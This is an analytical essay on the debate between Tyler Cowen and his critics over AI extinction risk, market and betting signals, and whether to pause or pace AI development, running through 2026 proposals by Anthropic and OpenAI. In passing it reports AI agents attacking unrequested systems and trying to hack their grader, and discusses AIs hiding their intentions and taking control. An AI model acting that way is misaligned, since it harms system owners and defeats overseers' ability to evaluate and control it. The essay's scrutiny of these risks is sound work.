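| The first list, with "AI kills everyone" split into five versions | 7 | 5 | 71% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. Even when the futures really are equally likely, we learn little about the overall risk of extinction from the fact that each one is improbable. If there are twenty such futures, each has a 5 percent chance, but if humanity dies out in eight of them, the risk of extinction is 40 percent.

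The remaining possibility was that Cowen thought an unproved danger should count as zero. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. That was true, because nobody had yet studied the question, but it was no reason to think the virus did not spread.

Alexander estimated the risk that AI causes extinction at 33 percent, and complained that Cowen would only call it a "distant possibility". That might mean 1 percent or 33 percent, and a reader needs to know which. But Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance doesn't settle the number either. He wrote that someone with no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should say 50 percent. If a bloxor might be greeblic, gromic or neither, the same reasoning gives 33 percent, so ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular number, high or low.

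Alexander was also a little unfair. Cowen never wrote that AI would be fine because nobody can predict it. His case for going ahead also depends on the claim that stasis is over, which Alexander hardly discussed. But Cowen did write that the good from the new technology would "considerably outweigh the bad", which he can't know if nobody can make long-run forecasts about AI. His evidence is that fire and printing worked out well, which is the sort of base rate Alexander had questioned. The sample is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record an invention that killed everybody.

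### Must doom be a specific scenario?

Mowshowitz made a different objection. Cowen treats extinction as one specific scenario among many, but Mowshowitz thinks most scenarios end in it. If people build machines that are smarter and faster than humans, can copy themselves and pursue goals, he expects the machines to take control of the future, whatever the details. He compared this with predicting, early in human history, that people who had mastered fire would spread across the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on. That prediction would have been right, even though nobody could have foreseen the steam engine. If machines whose values nobody chose take control, he thinks most of the resulting worlds would contain little that humans care about.

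This is a better answer to Cowen than Alexander's, because it grants that specific futures are unpredictable. But Mowshowitz supports part of it by saying that most possible minds, or most arrangements of matter, would be worthless to us, which is close to counting scenarios. Companies train their systems on human writing and reject versions that behave badly, rather than picking minds at random, so the share of bad minds among all possible ones is weak evidence about the ones they will build. The fire analogy avoids this weakness by showing that greater intelligence has brought control before. However, fire made no decisions about how it was used, and nobody trained early humans to look after other animals.

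### Why a long argument can mislead

Cowen's best defence is his warning about an "illusion of predictability". He mocked what he described as nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts from LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. The longer people argue about the future of AI, the more confident they become, although each step they add is another chance to be wrong. If each of nine independent steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of being right. At 80 percent a step, that falls to 13 percent.

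*Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly argues that a forecast that looks more than a decade ahead and depends on several assumptions moves from the knowable to the unknowable.

Cowen added that destruction is easier to imagine than adaptation. A person in 1900 could easily have foreseen that cars would kill pedestrians. Traffic lights, driving tests, seat belts and insurance would have been much harder to foresee, because thousands of people worked them out separately over decades. Cowen appealed to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed that no single mind can hold the knowledge scattered through a society. On this view, someone speculating alone about AI will tend to list the dangers and miss most of the remedies.

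This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom. It is a much weaker objection to a moderate estimate, since even a 13 percent risk of extinction would be enormous. Not every argument for danger is a single chain, because a catastrophe that can happen in several ways doesn't depend on any one of them. And people adapted to cars over decades by learning from accidents, which they can't do after an extinction.

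Cowen's defence has also weakened with time. He accepted that people can predict, imperfectly, the short-run effects of a new technology. In 2023 many researchers expected AGI to be decades away. If Aaronson is right that the great change has already begun, some of the questions Cowen called unanswerable are now about the next few years.

### Show us your models

In May 2023 Cowen made the argument on Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to the summary in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. On the podcast he complained that after about twenty years nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have models that others can test against data, but he thought the worriers mostly wrote long essays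 that stacked one argument on another.

Economists had built some models of existential risk. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In that model, risk rises while a society is eager to consume more, then falls once it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the risk from AI against faster growth and concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, though its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

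These models show how a society should respond to a given danger, but not how AI would cause one. Cowen had asked for a model of the cause, so his complaint was partly justified. But the lack of a tested model is a reason to doubt every estimate of the risk, including a low one. Cowen also has no tested model for his own growth forecast.

### What bond prices can tell us

Cowen's other test was the financial markets. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) had already introduced readers to an argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who look at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. The textbook version is the Ramsey rule, to which one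 can add a term for extinction:

real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1 percent and growth is 2 percent, so the rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30 percent, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31 percent. If they expected growth to stay at 2 percent but also expected a 5 percent risk of extinction each year, the rate would be 8 percent.

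In January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. The three economists inferred that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. In their later paper, they used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

But low rates don't show that AI is safe. Safe AI and deadly AI would both push rates up, so anyone who takes low rates as evidence against extinction must also take them as evidence against an AI boom. Low rates fit Cowen's modest growth forecast quite well.

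Later work, some of it on Cowen's own blog, has made the interest-rate signal harder to interpret. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker argued that if AI creates much better things to buy, a dollar will be worth more in the future and people will save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth jumps from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

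### Cowen's challenge to bet

Cowen also thinks that people who fear AI should bet accordingly. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he told them to buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays out only after a crash. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year. Hardly any worriers do so, and he wrote that this may be because deep down they don't expect things to go that badly.

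The journalist Tom Chivers expects AI to enrich the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. A bet on a market crash would lose money if AI enriches the economy, and nobody would be alive to collect if it kills everyone. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a frightening stage when markets have crashed but people are still alive to collect.

That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the puts a bargain. Suppose a worrier sees a 10 percent chance of such a crash over the next ten years and spends $10,000 a year on puts. The total could reach $100,000, so the puts would have to pay about $1 million in a crash to break even on average. And the money would help only if the disaster stopped short of extinction or left some time to spend it.

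The commentator Matthew Yglesias gave a simpler answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He wrote that worriers believe AI will transform the economy and that this might lead to extinction. In his view, the first belief matters more to an investor, and optimists share it. The opposite investment view is that AI is a bubble. Worriers had advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or to take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock.

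Cowen had tried to answer this reply in advance by calling share purchases "easy bets", because they earn a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong. But Yglesias also described worriers who recommend call options, which expire worthless unless the market rises steeply. Buying those is a real gamble, though it is a bet on how powerful AI will be, and an optimist would make the same one. Yglesias admitted that it was "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

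Cowen continued to make the interest-rate argument in September. In *Wednesday assorted links* (2026), he shared a remark from X that if the only outcomes were doom and a stock-market boom, bond rates would soar, since nobody would want to lend at 5 percent. This version has the same problems as the earlier ones.

Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on extinction directly, by paying the worrier first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026), he describes giving Greg Colburn $250. If the world still exists on 1 January 2030, Colburn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting that AI will kill everyone, took a similar bet in 2017.

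Colburn is in effect borrowing at about 20 percent a year after inflation. If he could get a loan elsewhere at 5 percent, the bet makes financial sense only if he thinks there is about a 40 percent chance the world will end before 2030. Alexander's 33 percent estimate had no deadline, so he should turn the bet down. So a person can sincerely believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still have no good bet to make.

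### If stasis is ending anyway

Cowen himself raised the objection that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that stasis is ending, so Americans will face radical uncertainty whether or not they go ahead with AI. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone has to fly eventually, it makes sense to work on the plane's safety.

Cowen's answer is also partly circular. He expects AI to be the main thing that ends the long period of slow technological change, so he can't use the end of that period to show that stopping AI is pointless. He does name two causes that don't depend on AI, biomedicine (which he mentions only as a possibility) and the strain on American power from Ukraine and Taiwan. Together they make it plausible that the old stability won't last.

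Even so, his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the coming upheaval would carry a 2 percent risk of extinction without AI. Going ahead might raise that to 7 percent, or it might lower it to 1 percent, because Cowen expects AI to help with other existential risks. Stability ends in every case, and the right decision depends on which figure is closer to the truth. Cowen can't say which, because he thinks such futures are unknowable. Yet when defending *Stubborn Attachments*, he said that extinction deserves special weight. By his own standard, he needs some reason to think the added risk is small.

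In his most quoted line, Cowen asked what kind of civilisation "turns away from the challenge of dealing with more...intelligence". He also wondered whether such a society would survive for long in any case. There is something to this, since a country that refuses every difficult technology may lose the ability to solve its other problems. But it doesn't show that uncertainty favours going ahead. The worriers doubt that people would stay in charge of the new intelligence, and courage has no bearing on that. Mowshowitz said he would gladly make everyone smarter, but he objected to building alien minds that nobody knows how to control.

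By summer 2026 Cowen was putting more weight on the claim that AI is inevitable. He wrote in a Free Press column that "not much" could stop AI or significantly slow it down. If he is right, there is little left to decide, but that would not make going ahead a good choice for anyone who could still choose.

Chow and colleagues cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which a technology might cause a disaster and nobody can undo its adoption. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually and see what happens. The model's disasters fall short of extinction, and a risk of extinction would presumably strengthen the case for caution. But going slowly helps only if people learn something useful in the meantime, and Cowen could reply that people learn about AI mainly by building and using it.

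## Would a pause do more harm than good?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause. The signers, who included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and public money for safety research, but not a halt to AI research in general. Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* reprints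 the full text.

Cowen replied within days in a Marginal Revolution post, *The permanent pause?*, where he cited a Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. He had little against most of the proposed institutions, but he complained that the signers ignored public choice, the study of how politicians and officials respond to their own incentives. He asked how well they expected Congress to handle AI when it struggled with the debt ceiling, and whether the result would be a regulator "as good as the CDC", the health agency that had sent out faulty Covid tests in 2020.

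In a Bloomberg column of 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) argued that a slowdown would accomplish very little while politicising AI, damaging national security and perhaps driving talented people out of some of America's most innovative companies. He added that even a voluntary pause would attract attention from Congress. Politicians would polarise the issue, nobody would know what proof should allow work to resume, and the delay might go on indefinitely.

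### Would six months have stayed six months?

Mowshowitz answered that Cowen was attacking a government programme that nobody had proposed. At most four companies could have trained anything stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months, and the idea was for them to agree not to. He compared Cowen's demand for a full plan to refusing a ceasefire until both sides had settled their future trade agreements.

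Mowshowitz also agreed with Cowen that the pause would hardly slow AI down, since companies could go on collecting data and building products on GPT-4. He thought the main benefit was practice at cooperating. Companies often fail to cooperate because each expects the others not to, so he thought they should start early, because by the time it was urgent it would be too late.

This is a good reply to the charge that a pause would achieve nothing, but it is too generous to the letter. The signers asked governments to step in if the companies failed to act, so Cowen had good reason to ask how governments would behave. No major laboratory paused, and less than four months after the letter, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

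Mowshowitz's biggest worry was close to Cowen's. The signers wanted developers to build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". Nobody could have shown that about the car or the printing press, and he thought the standard came close to a ban. In an editorial quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), Bloomberg's editors saw little harm in a brief pause but also objected to the standard, calling it "a formula for outright stagnation". Mowshowitz would have asked only for good evidence that a new system can be contained and does not threaten human existence.

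In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett sorted past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The short ones included the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The lasting ones include bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Barnett's most worrying case is Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

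The DNA moratorium is the closest match to what Mowshowitz had in mind. Biologists called it themselves, met at Asilomar in California the following February, and agreed on safety rules that let the work resume. Barnett's example of nuclear testing doesn't fully support either side. The 1958 moratorium did lead to a permanent ban on tests above ground, as he says, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty. A rival defected, as Cowen would expect, but the failed attempt still preceded the kind of lasting agreement Mowshowitz would hope for.

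It is hard to say which group an AI pause would join. Cloning had few investors to lobby for its return, whereas AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake in a restart. But the biologists had a fairly definite safety question to answer. Barnett pointed out that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, because a dangerous one might hide its intentions, and that people might want the pause to continue to protect their jobs. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate covers every way such restrictions might come about, not only a six-month pause that is never lifted.

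Barnett also thought that a pause of several decades would probably require a global police state, much as Cowen had said in 2018 about halting technology in general. The price of computing halves every two or three years, and in computer vision the computing needed for a given result had been halving about every nine months. If research continued at that rate during a ten-year ban, the computing needed would fall about ten-thousandfold, and far more people could break the ban.

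### The race with China

If a ban is that hard to enforce, it is also unlikely to last. Cowen warned both that a pause might never end and that it would accomplish very little. These claims fit together best if American companies stop while their foreign rivals continue, so his argument depends at least as much on what China does as on what Congress does.

Cowen returned to the subject on 15 March 2026 in a Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its subtitle, putting the brakes on AI is tempting for the government, but "our enemies won't". Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on AI data centres, and others expected the government to take over the leading companies. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued that either course would make the United States lose its lead. Even in China, he said, private companies had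 built the strongest models, and no government department could pay researchers tens of millions of dollars or run software projects of this size. He accepted that AI makes cyberattacks and bioweapons easier, but thought that countries would race to build new weapons anyway and that this race suited American strengths.

Cowen wants the United States to stay ahead for cultural as well as military reasons. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said the smartest AIs are "very western" and called this arguably the biggest soft-power victory in human history.

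A common reply is that AI may not be a race, because it may have no finish line. An article in Lawfare argues that an American lead is useful, but that governments should still weigh AI's costs and benefits as they do for other technologies. A country that is nine months ahead can also pause for six months and still be ahead. This is an argument for a short pause but not for a long one, and some of the strongest supporters of a pause agree. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

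Lifland and Cowen agree that a long pause by one country would fail, but they disagree about whether China would ever accept a deal. There is very little evidence either way. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which shows that the two governments can agree on something, though the hotline does not slow AI development in either country.

Cowen wrote in his August column in The Free Press that "not much" could stop AI, but the column was mostly about money. A hedge fund that invests in AI had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July, and some readers feared that a bubble was bursting. Cowen replied that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and that the foundations of AI would likewise outlast a few bankruptcies. This is a good argument that a crash would not end AI, but it has less to do with whether the people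 building AI might choose to slow down.

### When the companies proposed to slow down

The following month, one of them did propose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower improvement in the most capable models. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

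His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He insisted that pacing does not mean halting.

Amodei also thought that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense". The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That supports Cowen's claim that a pause would have accomplished little. In *The permanent pause?*, Cowen had asked whether anyone could stop progress in AI without also stopping progress in safety testing. In 2023 the answer was probably no, because safety researchers needed better models to study.

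By 2026 alignment researchers had capable models to study. Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, one of Cowen's best arguments against the 2023 pause is now an argument for slowing down. Amodei is not neutral, because his view of 2023 excuses his own company for continuing to train larger models.

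Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he proposed a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. This partly answers Cowen's question about what proof would let work resume, because the waiting period would end on a known date with no proof required. However, Amodei would also let an agency extend the period substantially and let the government block models it considers too dangerous. Officials could use those powers to prolong a delay in the way Cowen feared in 2023.

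Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. But they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

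These proposals weaken Cowen's claim that not much could slow AI, since the people making them run two of the companies that set the pace of AI development. But the proposals have changed little so far. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay one large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, the waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and the delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Even the 60-to-90-day period that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone full automation by only about two months.

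Cowen also predicted in 2023 that a pause would politicise AI, drag on and drive talent away. AI became political without a pause. By March 2026 Sanders wanted a moratorium, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over whether the government should use Claude. The fear of politicising AI is therefore no longer much of a reason to avoid a pause. Cowen's other two predictions remain untested because no pause took place.

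Mowshowitz's claim about early practice is untested for the same reason. Amodei says some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and will need government support, and companies could have started on that problem in 2023. But they arrived at their proposals without early practice, so it can't have been essential.

As of early December 2026, Cowen does not seem to have replied publicly to the pacing proposals. He is open to some attempts to steer AI. According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, he joined hundreds of economists and others in signing a statement that calls for "incentives, guardrails and institutions" to make AI complement human workers. But signing it doesn't mean he supports pacing, nor does his August column mean he rejects it.

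### What a delay would cost

Bloomberg's editors thought the letter's standard would lead to stagnation. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* goes further and compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison assumes that AI will raise growth tenfold or more and eventually drive nearly all of it. Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If he is right, a pause would leave growth roughly where it has been, prolonging the Great Stagnation for a while but not deepening it.

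Amodei expects far more growth. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), John Collison, who co-founded Stripe with his brother Patrick, asked him whether the biggest risk was missing out on growth of 10 percent a year. Amodei said he understood the harm in missing out, having lost family members to diseases that became curable a few years later. But he thought the real choice was whether to accept 9 percent growth instead of 10 as insurance against AI's dangers.

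It is possible to put a rough price on that insurance using Cowen's forecast, though neither he nor Amodei has published this calculation. Suppose a pause holds growth at 2 percent for one year instead of 2.5, and growth is the same afterwards as it would have been anyway:

1.020 ÷ 1.025 ≈ 0.995

Output is then about 0.5 percent lower in every later year. On output alone, losing 0.5 percent of all future output for certain is about as bad as a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, which would eliminate all of it. The pause therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point, say from 10 percent to 9.5. If AI would add five percentage points to growth instead of half a point, the pause has to cut the risk by nearly five points.

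| Length of pause | Permanent loss of output if AI adds 0.5 points to growth | Permanent loss of output if AI adds 5 points to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| One year | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Ten years | 4.8% | 38% |

Given Cowen's low growth forecast, a short pause would therefore seem to sacrifice little economic output. The loss may be even smaller than the table suggests, because people could go on using existing models. The institutions that Cowen blames for holding growth back are so slow that a six-month gap between models would hardly affect them.

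The table also shows why it matters whether a pause would end on time. If a six-month pause had a one-in-ten chance of lasting ten years, its expected cost on Cowen's forecast would nearly triple, to about 0.7 percent of output. If five points of growth were at stake, a ten-year pause would not save as much expected output as it lost, even if it removed the whole of Scott Alexander's 33 percent risk.

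Lost output is an incomplete measure of a pause's harm, most obviously because it omits the lives that earlier cures would save. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so if AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, a year's delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths. That is a terrible loss, but cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would save about 40 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Lost output also omits any harm from losing the lead to China and any damage from bad regulation that outlasts the pause. Neither has an agreed monetary value, and either could be larger than the lost output.

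More fundamentally, a delay might not reduce the risk at all. Companies would keep acquiring chips during a pause, so the first models trained afterwards might suddenly be far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied. The extra time would also help only if researchers learned enough from it. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a large difference, while Lifland thinks the work will take many years. If Lifland is right, a one-year pause might add very little safety, and the choice would be between a much longer pause, with China's agreement, and no pause.
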